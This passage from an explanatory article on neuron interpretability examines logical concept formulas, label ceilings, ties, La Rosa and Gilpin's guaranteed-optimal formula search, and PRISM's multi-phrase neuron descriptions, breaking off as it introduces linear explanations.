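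The neuron fires for tables only in dining rooms and for lamps only in bedrooms. The formula is incremental, short and perfect by the usual measure, but it contains neither combination. It describes the neuron as detecting tables and lamps except in offices, which fits only because all the other tables and lamps in this dataset are in offices. A reader might wrongly suppose that offices suppress the neuron.

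Several formulas now fit the neuron perfectly, and their meanings can be quite different. New photographs could tell these three apart.

| New location | (table AND dining room) OR (lamp AND bedroom) | (table OR lamp) AND (dining room OR bedroom) | (table OR lamp) AND NOT office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in a bedroom | off | on | on |
| Lamp in a dining room | off | on | on |
| Table in a kitchen | off | off | on |

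A search limited to three concepts would find only the formula in the last column. If the neuron responds to just the two original combinations, that formula would be wrong about all three photographs. Testing on new images would expose the error only if they included unfamiliar pairings of objects and rooms. More photographs of dining rooms, bedrooms and offices like the original ones would leave the score at 1.

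The new label also changes which partial formulas are useful to the search. Extending "table OR lamp" didn't help before, but it is now the first part of the best formula. A search that keeps only "table AND dining room" reaches 2/3 at length three and misses the perfect formula. So whether a partial formula is worth keeping can depend on a concept that the search hasn't yet added.

### A missing label and the ceiling it sets

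Removing labels can lower the best possible score more than limiting the formula does. Suppose the dataset has no "dining room" or "office" label, leaving only "table", "lamp" and "bedroom". Then no formula can score above 2/3, however long it is or however its terms are bracketed.

A formula depends only on the labels at each location, so if two locations have identical labels, every formula is on at both or off at both. We can therefore sort the locations into groups with identical labels, and the best a formula can do is include the right groups.

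| Labels | Neuron fires | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| lamp, bedroom | 50 | 0 |
| table | 50 | 50 |
| lamp | 0 | 50 |
| bedroom | 0 | 150 |

By the earlier rule for OR, including a group raises the score if its ratio of firing to silent locations is higher than the current score. We can therefore start with the group that has the highest ratio and continue until the next group no longer helps:

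1. Lamps in bedrooms match 50 firing locations with no extras, for a score of 50/100, or 1/2.
2. Tables have a ratio of 50 to 50, or 1, which is higher than 1/2. Including them raises the score to 100/150, or 2/3.
3. The remaining groups contain no firing locations, so including either of them would lower the score.

The ceiling is therefore 2/3. With "dining room" missing, tables that activate the neuron have the same label as tables that don't, so no logical combination of labels can separate them. The ceiling is 1 with all four original labels, because the neuron fires for either every member of a group or none.

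The formula that reaches the lower ceiling is "(lamp AND bedroom) OR table", which also tied for the best score when "dining room" was available. The same formula can therefore get the same score either because the dataset lacks a label or because the formula can't use the label properly. We can tell which by calculating the ceiling, which only requires counting the locations in each group.

The ceiling may be less informative for a real dataset with over a thousand concepts. Many combinations of labels could occur at only a few locations, and a long enough formula could select exactly those where the neuron fires. A ceiling near 1 would then show only that the labels differ from one location to another, and a formula that reached it might fail on new images. A low ceiling is more useful because it proves that no search over the same labels can find a good explanation.

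### Six concepts competing for three places

Formulas can also tie because a neuron responds to more concepts than the length limit allows. Another made-up neuron fires wherever there is a bed, car, tree, sink, boat or tower, and nowhere else. These six concepts don't overlap, and each covers the same number of locations.

Any three of the six concepts joined with OR cover half of the firing locations and no others, so the IoU is 1/2. No other three-concept formula does better, because AND and AND NOT can't improve the score when concepts don't overlap. There are 20 ways to choose three concepts from six, so 20 formulas tie for best, not counting changes in the order of the concepts.

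| Maximum length | Best IoU | Number of best formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 15 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 20 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 15 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

A search that reports one of the 20 formulas doesn't reveal the other 19. Of those 19, nine share two concepts with "bed OR car OR tree", nine share one, and "sink OR boat OR tower" shares none. Two researchers could report "bed OR car OR tree" and "sink OR boat OR tower" for the same neuron, with the same score, and appear to disagree completely.

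Exact ties like this would be rare in real data, but near-ties don't require such a coincidence. If the six concepts covered 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 105 locations, the single best formula would be made up of the three largest concepts and score 0.507, while the worst of the 20 would score 0.493. La Rosa and Gilpin say that exact ties and near-ties between very different formulas may occur in trained networks.

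Allowing more concepts solves this problem, since the formula with all six is incremental and scores 1. For the neuron with tables and lamps, more concepts don't help unless the brackets change too. A tie at three concepts therefore doesn't show whether a longer incremental formula would do better.

### Four separate losses

The gap between a formula's score and 1 can thus come from the labels, the shape of the formula, its maximum length or the search. To separate them, let $S_{\text{labels}}$ be the ceiling set by the labels, $S_{\text{shape}}$ the best score of an incremental formula of any length, $S_{\text{length}}$ the best score of an incremental formula within the length limit, and $S_{\text{found}}$ the score that the search returns. None of these can be higher than the one before it, and the gap divides into four parts:

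$$1 - S_{\text{found}} = \underbrace{(1 - S_{\text{labels}})}_{\text{labels}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{labels}} - S_{\text{shape}})}_{\text{shape}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{shape}} - S_{\text{length}})}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{length}} - S_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search}}$$

The next table applies this to the two made-up neurons. The search finds the best formula within the limit except where the table lists a reason for a search loss.

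| Case | Score found | Labels | Shape | Length | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labels, up to three concepts, search keeps only "table OR lamp" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Four labels, up to two concepts | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| "Dining room" missing, up to three concepts | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Office" added, up to three concepts, search keeps only "table AND dining room" | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
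| Six separate concepts, up to three concepts | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the search could return the same formula, "table OR lamp", with the same score. A wider beam would improve the result in one case but not in the other, where the limit of two concepts prevents a better formula.

How much of the loss we attribute to shape and how much to length depends on which restriction we lift first. With four labels and a limit of three concepts, the table lists a loss of 1/3 under shape, because longer incremental formulas don't help. But different brackets alone don't help either, because a formula with three concepts has to leave one out, which has the same effect as removing its label. The ceiling is 2/3 without one of the rooms and 1/2 without one of the objects. To get above 2/3, a formula needs both a fourth concept and different brackets. La Rosa and Gilpin likewise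 expect that capturing parallel relationships in trained networks would require relaxing both restrictions.

For a trained network, researchers can calculate the label ceiling by counting, although noise in the neuron's activity or misalignment of its enlarged activation map will affect the result. The search loss is much harder to measure because it requires finding the best score among billions of formulas that a beam search never examines.

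## The best three-concept formulas, found by guaranteed search

La Rosa and Gilpin designed an algorithm that finds this best score for neurons in trained networks, and proved that it can't miss a better formula. They released *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* in November 2025 and gave a talk on it at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Unless otherwise stated, the results below come from the May 2026 revision.

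### Which formulas count

"Best" here means best among the formulas that satisfy three assumptions, which earlier studies had made without spelling them out:

- Each concept appears at most once in a formula.
- Formulas are incremental, so each step adds one concept to everything before it.
- An operator can't switch a location on if both of its inputs are off there.

OR, AND and AND NOT all meet the third condition. "A OR NOT B" does not, because it is true wherever B is absent, including places where annotators labelled nothing.

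With $c$ concepts, three operators and a maximum length of $n$, the number of formulas is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 3^{k-1}\,c\,(c-1)\cdots(c-k+1).$$

With the 1,198 Broden concepts in this study and a maximum length of three, there are about 15.4 billion possible formulas, counting "A OR B" and "B OR A" separately. Plain beam search took about 0.11 seconds per formula in the same study, so scoring all of them at that speed would take about 54 years for one neuron.

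In their conference slides, La Rosa and Gilpin put the time for an exhaustive search at about 400 million hours, or over 45,000 years. This looks like a slip, because they seem to have multiplied their assumed time per formula, 0.005 seconds, by 280 trillion, which is their count of elementary operations, not formulas. An exhaustive search would still be impractical at 54 years per neuron.

### What the counts reveal about a formula

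The algorithm avoids most of this work by estimating a formula's score from a few numbers stored for each concept. La Rosa and Gilpin first divide the labelled locations into those with exactly one label, which they call unique, and those with several, which they call common. The IoU then becomes

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I_U + I_C}{|N| + E_U + E_C},$$

where $I_U$ and $I_C$ are the matched firing locations with one label and with several, $E_U$ and $E_C$ are the corresponding extras, and $|N|$ is the number of locations where the neuron fires. The score is the same as before. The third assumption is what makes the split work, since it ensures that a formula never covers an unlabelled location.

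The split helps because the counts determine the result exactly at single-label locations. OR adds the two sides' counts. AND removes all these locations, since none has both labels. AND NOT keeps all the locations on the left-hand side. At locations with several labels, the result depends on how much the two sides overlap, so the counts give only a range.

Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations in a photograph, of which 40 have one label and 60 have several. Another 200 locations have several labels, but the neuron is silent there. The stored counts for two concepts are:

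| Concept | Matches, one label | Matches, several labels | Extras, one label | Extras, several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| white | 5 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

At single-label locations, "table OR white" has exactly 15 matches and 30 extras. At the other locations, it has at least 40 matches, the number it would have if every matched table location were also white. It has at most 60, because the neuron fires at only 60 of these locations. By the same reasoning, it has between 100 and 140 extras there. The lowest possible IoU is therefore 55/270 and the highest is 75/230.

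| Formula | Lowest possible IoU | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| table OR white | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| table AND white | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| table AND NOT white | 0.06 | 0.25 |

These limits apply only to the formula as it stands, so a second calculation gives an upper limit for every longer formula that could be built from it within the maximum length. This calculation assumes the best possible additions: a concept joined with OR adds as many new matches as any concept in the photograph could supply, without adding extras, and a concept joined with AND NOT removes every extra that has several labels, without removing any matches.

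Suppose no concept in this photograph matches more than 20 of the firing locations that have one label, or more than 50 of those that have several. Adding a third concept to "table OR white" could then raise its score to at most 95/230 (0.41) with OR, 50/100 (0.50) with AND and 75/130 (0.58) with AND NOT. If the search has already found a formula that scores 0.60, it can discard "table OR white" and all of its nearly 3,600 three-concept extensions without scoring any of them.

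The algorithm can calculate these limits photo by photo and add up the results, or it can use each concept's totals over the whole dataset, which is much faster but less precise. If the neuron fires on ten table locations in one photograph and ten white locations in another, the photo-by-photo method shows that "table AND white" matches nothing, while the totals allow up to ten matches. The algorithm therefore starts with the totals and recalculates photo by photo only for the most promising candidates.

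### Why the search can't miss a better formula

The algorithm is a best-first search, which always works next on the candidate with the highest upper limit:

1. Put every single concept in a queue, ordered by the highest score that any formula starting with it might reach.
2. Take the first candidate. If its limit comes from dataset totals, replace it with the photo-by-photo limit and put the candidate back in the queue.
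3. If the candidate already has a photo-by-photo limit and can still grow, join every other concept to it with every operator and add the results to the queue. If it is a finished formula, calculate its exact IoU.
4. Whenever a lower limit shows that some formula is certain to reach a higher score than was previously known, delete all candidates whose upper limit is below that score.
5. Stop when the queue is empty.

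Exact scores also improve the remaining estimates. Scoring "(A AND B) OR C" gives the algorithm the exact counts for "A AND B", which it can use to correct the limits for "(A AND B) OR D". It makes 2,000 to 3,000 such corrections per neuron on average.

The guarantee depends on the upper limits never being too low. Limits that are too high only slow the search. Suppose the best formula scores 0.10. Every partial formula that leads to it must have an upper limit of at least 0.10. The deletion threshold can never exceed 0.10, because it is always a score that some formula is certain to reach. The algorithm therefore can't delete those partial formulas, and must reach the best formula before the queue runs out. If one of them could get a limit of 0.08, the algorithm would delete it after finding another formula that scores 0.09, and could miss the best formula.

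The guarantee applies to one choice of photographs, labels, activation range and maximum length. Changing any of these can change which formula is best.

### What the guarantee costs

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the algorithm on 50 random neurons from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They used the top 0.5 per cent of activations and formulas of up to three concepts. For comparison, they ran beam search with a beam size of five. The table gives the average number of seconds per neuron on one graphics card.

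| Search | ADE20k, 847 concepts that never overlap | Broden, 1,198 concepts that often overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed search | 91 | 5,768 |
| Plain beam search | 450 | 5,929 |
| Beam search with MMESH | 38 | 102 |
| Beam search with the new limits | 12 | 123 |

On Broden, the guaranteed search took about as long as plain beam search. The difference of 161 seconds is small compared with the variation between neurons, which had a standard deviation of 1,297 seconds. The guaranteed search was slower for AlexNet (6,949 seconds against 6,673) and DenseNet (7,699 seconds against 6,556).

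Plain beam search calculated exact scores for about 53,800 formulas per neuron. The guaranteed search did so for only 47 on average, but it estimated limits on the scores of 128 million. It skipped more than 99 per cent of the 15.4 billion formulas without estimating limits for them.

MMESH is the more relevant comparison because it returns the same formulas as plain beam search in a fraction of the time. At these speeds, searching for formulas for all 512 neurons in the layer would take about 34 days with the guaranteed search and 15 hours with MMESH. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running a beam search first and using the guaranteed search only on neurons whose formulas fit reasonably well.

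### How often beam search falls short

On Broden, the guaranteed search and beam search returned different formulas for 9 per cent of the ResNet's neurons, 23 per cent of AlexNet's and 39 per cent of DenseNet's. In the first version of the study, the figures were 8, 22 and 39 per cent. La Rosa and Gilpin sort the differences into three categories.

| Network | Neurons with a different formula | Different concepts, higher IoU | Same concepts connected differently, higher IoU | Same concepts connected differently, equal IoU | Mean IoU where the formulas differ, beam search → guaranteed |
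|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% | 0.073 → 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.046 → 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% | 0.039 → 0.041 |

These percentages can't refer to the 50 neurons in the timing test, since 9 per cent of 50 is 4.5. La Rosa and Gilpin say the mean scores cover all the units in the layer where the two formulas differ, and the percentages fit that description. In the ResNet, 46 of 512 neurons would be 9 per cent, and splitting them into 35, 3 and 8 would match the table's shares to within rounding. In AlexNet, 59 of 256 neurons would be 23 per cent.

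In the summary on the conference website, La Rosa and Gilpin say that up to 40 per cent of earlier explanations are suboptimal. That figure includes neurons for which beam search found a formula with the highest possible IoU but connected the concepts differently. If those neurons are excluded, beam search did not reach the highest possible IoU for about 7 per cent of neurons in the ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 28 per cent in DenseNet.

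When beam search misses the best formula, the difference in IoU is usually small. For the ResNet neurons where the two searches find different formulas, the guaranteed search raises the mean IoU by 0.004. Averaged over the whole layer, the gain is about 0.0004. By comparison, Mu and Andreas gained 0.040 in the same kind of network by allowing ten concepts instead of one.

Of the four losses, the search accounts for 0.004 of the 0.927 gap between these ResNet neurons' scores and a perfect match. The rest must come from the labels, the shape of the formulas, the limit of three concepts and any noise in the neurons. A better search can therefore improve the fit only slightly, though it can still change the description a reader gets.

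### Small differences in score, large differences in wording

La Rosa and Gilpin print both formulas for the first nine ResNet neurons on which the two searches disagree, rather than selecting the most striking cases. Five of these neurons show how much the disagreements vary.

| Unit | Beam search | IoU | Guaranteed search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (balcony interior OR indoor control tower) OR home dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 |
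| 45 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 |
| 41 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
| 70 | (bed OR ball pit) OR pillow | 0.0610 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 |
| 91 | (pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky | 0.0611 | (pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent | 0.0611 |

For unit 30, the new formula scores 14 per cent higher and replaces a list of three scenes with a list that includes tables in dining rooms. The beam search adds one concept at a time, so it could reach this formula only by starting with "table AND dining room". If it had kept that pair, it would have tried adding "OR balcony interior" at the next step. The pair must therefore have scored too low to stay among the five best two-concept formulas.

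Two formulas for unit 45 nearly tie, and they differ in only one concept. Both include houses and roofs, but one excludes garages and the other excludes manufactured homes. Their scores differ by 0.0001, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either exclusion. A reader who saw only the winning formula might think the exclusion of garages was a notable fact about the neuron.

The formulas for unit 70 are just as close, but they suggest different things. One describes beds, ball pits and pillows, which suggests a detector of soft furnishings. The other might lead a reader to think that the colour brown suppresses the neuron. Both could still describe the same behaviour, since the brown part of a bed is often its wooden frame, and excluding it leaves the bedding.

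Unit 41 is a more extreme case because its two formulas share only one concept, butcher's shops. A neuron that responds to rough pinkish surfaces might match both "pink mountain" and "meat", which otherwise have no obvious connection. The guaranteed formula scores 0.0004 higher, though "butcher's shop, rubble or meat" may give a reader a better idea of what to look for.

The two formulas for unit 91 probably cover the same locations. "Pasture" is a scene label and covers the whole photograph, so "AND NOT sky" removes the sky from it. No pixel should be labeled both "tent" and "sky", so it makes no difference whether the exclusion also applies to tents. Unit 92 follows the same pattern, with highways and bridges in place of pastures and tents.

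Search errors can also affect whether a neuron looks polysemantic. For unit 56, beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", which suggests two separate things. The best formula, "(table OR chair) AND dining room", has a higher IoU (0.0508 instead of 0.0451) and can be read as a single concept, dining-room furniture. CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method, compares a neuron's response to each whole image with a list of concepts. It labels this neuron "indoor inn", with "hotel breakfast area" among its next choices. These labels fit the dining-room reading better than they fit lamps.

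Unit 39 shows the opposite. Beam search gave "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", which sounds coherent, while the best formula is "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool". Mu and Andreas had already found those three concepts with a beam of ten, and interpreted them as flat surfaces. Some of the failures in the new study may therefore come from its narrower beam. Widening the beam now adds little time. With ADE20k's labels and the new limits, increasing it from five formulas to 20 raised the time per neuron from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes.

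### Exclusions that the dataset never tests

La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron for which beam search returned:

(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room

This seems to mean that the neuron responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms. But the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so nobody can tell from it how the neuron would respond to one. La Rosa and Gilpin call this part of the explanation "unverified". The dataset does include flowers in dining rooms, so the exclusion has some evidence behind it for flowers. The guaranteed search returned a formula that applies it only to them:

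(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

La Rosa and Gilpin say beam search produced the first version because it can't change earlier choices. Once it has joined ball pits and flowers, any later exclusion has to apply to both. The search found the right mask, but only by adding a claim about ball pits that the photographs can't support.

The second formula is the more careful description. But the two formulas have equal scores, and the proof covers only the score, so it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm always chooses the better wording. A simple check could catch the problem in either kind of search. The algorithm already stores a table of which concepts overlap somewhere in the dataset, so for every "AND NOT X", a program could look up whether X overlaps each of the concepts before it, and move or flag the exclusion where it doesn't.

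Passing this check would only show that the dataset contains relevant examples. As with unit 106 and football fields, the exclusion could raise the score even if the neuron fired at flowers in dining rooms far more often than at the average location.

Connecting the same concepts differently can also change the score. For another neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The first describes white tables and white sinks, and the second describes white tables and sinks of any colour. This is a small real example of the tables and lamps problem, but here an incremental formula can express the distinction because only one object needs a restriction.

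### Ties as a sign of parallel relationships

According to La Rosa and Gilpin, the best formula may not fully describe a neuron if several formulas tie for the highest IoU, or if very different formulas have nearly the same IoU. In either case, they say, the neuron may encode parallel relationships, or something more complex that three concepts can't express.

La Rosa and Gilpin's experiments contain near-ties but no exact ties between formulas with different concepts. Whenever beam search and the guaranteed search chose different concepts, the scores also differed, though rounding sometimes hid the difference. They therefore treat exact ties as a theoretical possibility. The absence of exact ties is some evidence that they are rare, but the comparison involves only two formulas per neuron. The published algorithm replaces its current best formula only when it finds a strictly higher score,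 and it returns a single formula, so its output would not show whether others had tied with it.

For three of the nine ResNet neurons whose formulas the study prints, guaranteed search and beam search returned formulas with different concepts but scores less than 0.001 apart. These near-ties are visible only because beam search happened to return the runner-up or something close to it. For the 91 per cent of neurons where the two methods agree, the study doesn't show how close the next-best formula comes.

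A near-tie between formulas isn't enough to show that a neuron has parallel relationships. The formulas for unit 45 have almost the same score because they cover nearly the same houses and roofs. In unit 41, the different words could all refer to one property that has no label. A neuron can also have parallel relationships without any tie, as the example with white tables and flowers showed.

Comparing the firing locations that each formula matches would be more informative. Two formulas that match the same locations are rival descriptions of one part of the neuron's behaviour. If they match separate groups of locations, as "table AND dining room" and "lamp AND bedroom" do for the constructed neuron, each describes behaviour that the other misses. The algorithm has the masks needed for this comparison, but it would have to keep more than one formula.

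### What each remedy would cost

La Rosa and Gilpin list four ways to capture more of what such neurons do: allowing longer formulas, reporting several formulas, relaxing the assumptions about structure, or adding operators.

Longer formulas are harder to read, and the computation needed to guarantee the best one grows quickly. Each additional concept multiplies the number of Broden formulas by about 3,600, so there are about 55 trillion with up to four concepts. The upper limits also become less useful, because they assume that every remaining concept is ideal. La Rosa and Gilpin found that even at length three, the algorithm explored formulas almost level by level, like a breadth-first search.

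They still consider the method tractable for typical maximum lengths of three to ten concepts, because for any fixed length the number of formulas grows only polynomially with the number of concepts. That seems optimistic, since at length ten the polynomial includes the tenth power of 1,198. They report guaranteed results only for formulas of up to three concepts. Beam search with the new limits scales much better with formula length, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best formula. On ADE20k, raising the maximum length from three to 20 increased its time per neuron from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes.

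Reporting every formula within some distance of the best score would reveal ties and near-ties. The search would then have to keep candidates that can't beat the best score but might come close, which it now deletes. The list could also be long and repetitive. For unit 45, it might contain many versions of "house OR roof" with different minor exclusions, and the reader would have to work out which differences matter.

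Relaxing the incremental structure would allow formulas such as "(table AND dining room) OR (lamp AND bedroom)", which the constructed neuron needs, but it would also weaken the method's estimates. At present, the right-hand side of every step is a single concept with exact counts, so only the left-hand side is uncertain. If both sides could be formulas, both would have ranges of possible counts, and the limits on the combined score would be further apart. The algorithm would then have more formulas to consider and less information for ruling them out.

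Adding an operator requires calculating how it changes each of the four counts. If an operator can switch on an unlabelled location, the split into single-label and multi-label locations no longer adds up to the true IoU, and the algorithm might return a formula that isn't the best. Before adding an operator, La Rosa and Gilpin also want evidence that networks learn the relationship it expresses. Very general operators can slow the search. AND NOT already affects its later stages the most, because it lets the search try excluding almost anything.

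La Rosa and Gilpin think longer formulas and a freer structure would probably have to be combined, as they must be for the constructed neuron, even though the results would be harder to read. Their conference slides list relaxing the incremental structure and making the search faster as future work.

### How far the results reach

The best three-concept formulas still fit poorly, with an average IoU of 0.077 for the ResNet neurons where the two searches differ. The search guarantees that no formula of this kind has a higher IoU, but the best formula can be a poor description of the neuron.

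The fit is even worse in DenseNet, where beam search seems to fail most often. Of the first nine DenseNet neurons on which the searches disagree, seven have a best score below 0.04, La Rosa and Gilpin's cut-off for an interpretable neuron. All nine ResNet examples score above it. One of the seven DenseNet neurons has the formula "(bedroom OR supermarket) AND floor", with an IoU of 0.0125. When nothing fits well, many formulas have similar low scores, so it's not surprising that a beam search picks the wrong one. The figure of 39 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of misleading explanations than it seems.

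A small advantage in score may also disappear on new photographs. The guaranteed search picks the highest of 15.4 billion scores, and the more formulas a search considers, the more likely it is that part of the winner's lead is due to chance. La Rosa and Gilpin report no scores on photographs held back from the search. A lead of 0.0126, like the one for unit 30, may well persist on such photographs, but there's little reason to expect a lead of 0.0001 to persist.

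The written study covers only convolutional networks, but La Rosa and Gilpin's slides add EfficientViT, an image network based on the transformer, the design behind most language models. Beam search returned a different formula for 26 per cent of its neurons, and the three categories accounted for 67, 25 and 8 per cent of these. Those shares match eight, three and one out of 12 neurons, so the sample may have been small. Applying the method to sentences would be harder because words and sentences tend to have many labels at once. This leaves few or no locations with a single label, where the algorithm can calculate exact counts.

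La Rosa and Gilpin did not test the new formulas on users. They argue that the new formulas should be as easy to read as the old ones, because their form and length are unchanged, and should mislead less often, because they remove some unverified claims. The first point is reasonable, but the second depends on which formulas people misread. "(Pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" has the highest score for unit 41, but it might still give people a worse idea of the neuron than the formula it replaced.

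The guarantee may be most useful when the search finds only poor matches. If a beam search returns a formula with an IoU of 0.03, a better one might exist, but if the guaranteed search returns the same score, no incremental formula of up to three of these concepts can do better, so a wider beam won't help. Either the activations in that range have no clear relation to any concept, or describing them would take more concepts, different labels or a different kind of formula.

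## Several descriptions for one neuron instead of one formula

A search could report several formulas with similar scores, or a separate formula for each activation range. Some researchers have dropped logical formulas and instead write a phrase for each kind of input that activates a neuron, predict the neuron's activation from a weighted sum of concepts, or split the neuron into several.

### One phrase for each group of texts

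Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe each neuron of a language model with five short phrases. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Run the model on passages of 512 tokens from a large collection of web pages, and average the neuron's activation over each passage. Take 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1 per cent of these averages.
2. Use a sentence-embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. Sort the lists into five groups with k-means.
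3. Take the 20 passages with the highest average activation in each group and mark the tokens where the neuron is most active. Ask a large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for a short phrase that describes the common pattern.

Unlike Clustered Compositional Explanations, which groups activation values, PRISM groups inputs by their content, so it can separate two kinds of text that activate a neuron equally strongly. An image version of PRISM would probably put the constructed neuron's dining-room tables and bedroom lamps in different groups.

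PRISM's weakness is that it uses only inputs that activate the neuron. The 50 tables outside dining rooms would never enter the sample, so the language model would have no evidence for choosing between "table" and "table in a dining room". IoU would penalise "table" for including those 50 tables.

PRISM calculates two scores for the finished phrases. One, the polysemanticity score, measures how similar the five phrases are. PRISM converts each phrase into a vector, calculates the cosine of the angle between the vectors for each of the ten pairs, and averages the results. Despite its name, a lower polysemanticity score means that the neuron looks more polysemantic.

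The description score tests each phrase on new texts. A language model writes ten texts that include the described concept, and PRISM compares the neuron's average activation on them with its average activation on 1,000 random texts. The main measure, AUROC, is the share of pairs in which the generated text activates the neuron more:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the generated text has the higher activation}}{10 \times 1{,}000}.$$

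A score of 1 means that every generated text activates the neuron more than every random one, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

### How much the extra phrases add

Kopf and colleagues tested PRISM on neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and on features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. They chose about 60 neurons or features per model, from early, middle and late layers. The earlier methods in the comparison give only one description per neuron or feature. GPT-Explain, for example, uses GPT-4 to identify what a neuron's most activating texts have in common.

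| AUROC | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | GPT-2 Small, autoencoder features | Gemma 2, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five phrases | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, mean of five phrases | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best earlier method | 0.64 (GPT-Explain) | 0.59 (Transluce-Explain) | 0.57 (Output-Centric) | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) |

The best of five phrases has an unfair advantage over a single description because there are five chances of a high score. An earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives figures for a control experiment in which Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five phrases written for other neurons. The best of the five still averaged 0.65, slightly more than GPT-Explain's real descriptions. The 0.85 in the table should therefore be compared with 0.65, which still leaves a clear gain.

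The two PRISM rows also show how good the remaining phrases are. In GPT-2 XL, the best phrase averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, so the other four average 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.49 for the shuffled phrases, so the extra phrases for GPT-2 XL contain some real information. In Llama, the other four average only 0.47.

If a neuron responded to five things, texts about each of them should activate it, and all five phrases should score well. The Llama results look more like one useful phrase and four poor ones. Llama's phrases are also about as dissimilar as phrases from different neurons. Kopf and colleagues interpret this as greater diversity, but bad descriptions would be dissimilar too. A low polysemanticity score is good evidence of several meanings only if each phrase also passes the description test.

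The MaxAct baseline comes closest to isolating the effect of grouping. It applies PRISM's prompt to a neuron's five most activating texts without grouping them first, though it uses a different version of Gemini. In Llama it scored 0.54, slightly above PRISM's mean. Its published results for GPT-2 XL are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for GPT-2 Small and include a share of 11.86 per cent (7 out of 59), although the GPT-2 XL test used 60 neurons.

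Seven people also labelled PRISM's groups of texts for eight neurons or autoencoder features and rated how similar in meaning each set of labels was. Their ratings agreed well with PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. But the participants saw texts that PRISM had already grouped, so the agreement doesn't show that the grouping was right.

### Neuron 3815

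Kopf and colleagues' main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had listed it as "possibly monosemantic" in 2023. PRISM's phrases for it include:

- "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods"
- "Personal experiences or opinions"
- "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns"

Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts, but one pattern could produce all three descriptions, even though they sound unrelated. Expressions such as "a year" and "an hour" combine an indefinite article with a period of time, and they are common when people write about their own lives. A neuron that responded mainly to such expressions might fire on passages in all three groups. PRISM sorts whole passages by content, so it could put the same expression in different groups when it occurs in a product description and in a diary.

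PRISM prompts the language model to look for overarching concepts and not to list the marked tokens or quote the texts, so a reader can't tell from the phrases whether the same word was marked in every group. The vertical-rails example had the same problem, with objects instead of topics.

The study reports no numerical scores for neuron 3815, and the benchmark covers only layers 0, 20 and 40 of GPT-2 XL. A direct test would use short texts that each fit only one of the three phrases, such as "three chairs", "a chair" and an opinion with neither an article nor a number. If each text activated the neuron, the case for several meanings would be much stronger.

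### What the settings decide in advance

PRISM always returns five phrases, however many meanings a neuron has. If the neuron has only one, the language model has to identify the pattern that all five groups share. It did so for one Gemma feature, where every phrase referred to time. If the neuron has more than five meanings, some must share a group or be left out. For example, PRISM could not give a separate phrase to each meaning of the made-up neuron that fires for beds, cars, trees, sinks, boats and towers.

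PRISM can also miss rare concepts. If a concept accounts for 2 per cent of the 1,000 sampled passages, it supplies only 20 of them, and k-means may merge those with a larger group. The language model is then given only the 20 most activating passages from the merged group, which might include none about the rare concept. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of groups, PRISM may not find all of a neuron's concepts, or even the most important ones. When they increased the number of groups, the best phrase scored higher but the average phrase scored lower. Part of the rise in the best score again comes from having more attempts.

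Because PRISM selects texts by their average activation over a passage, it can miss a rare but very strong response that a threshold on individual activations would pick up. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 at one token in a passage and 0 at the other 511. The passage's average is about 0.02, so it ranks below a passage with a weak activation of 0.1 at every token.

The quality of the phrases also depends on how strongly the sampled texts activate the neuron. When Kopf and colleagues sampled from the top quarter of passages ranked by activation in GPT-2 XL, instead of the top 1 per cent, the best phrase still averaged 0.85. When they sampled from the bottom quarter, it averaged 0.69, hardly better than the 0.65 for shuffled phrases.

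### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, keep a single description per neuron but replace the logical operations with addition. Each concept gets a weight, and the predicted activation for an image $x$ is

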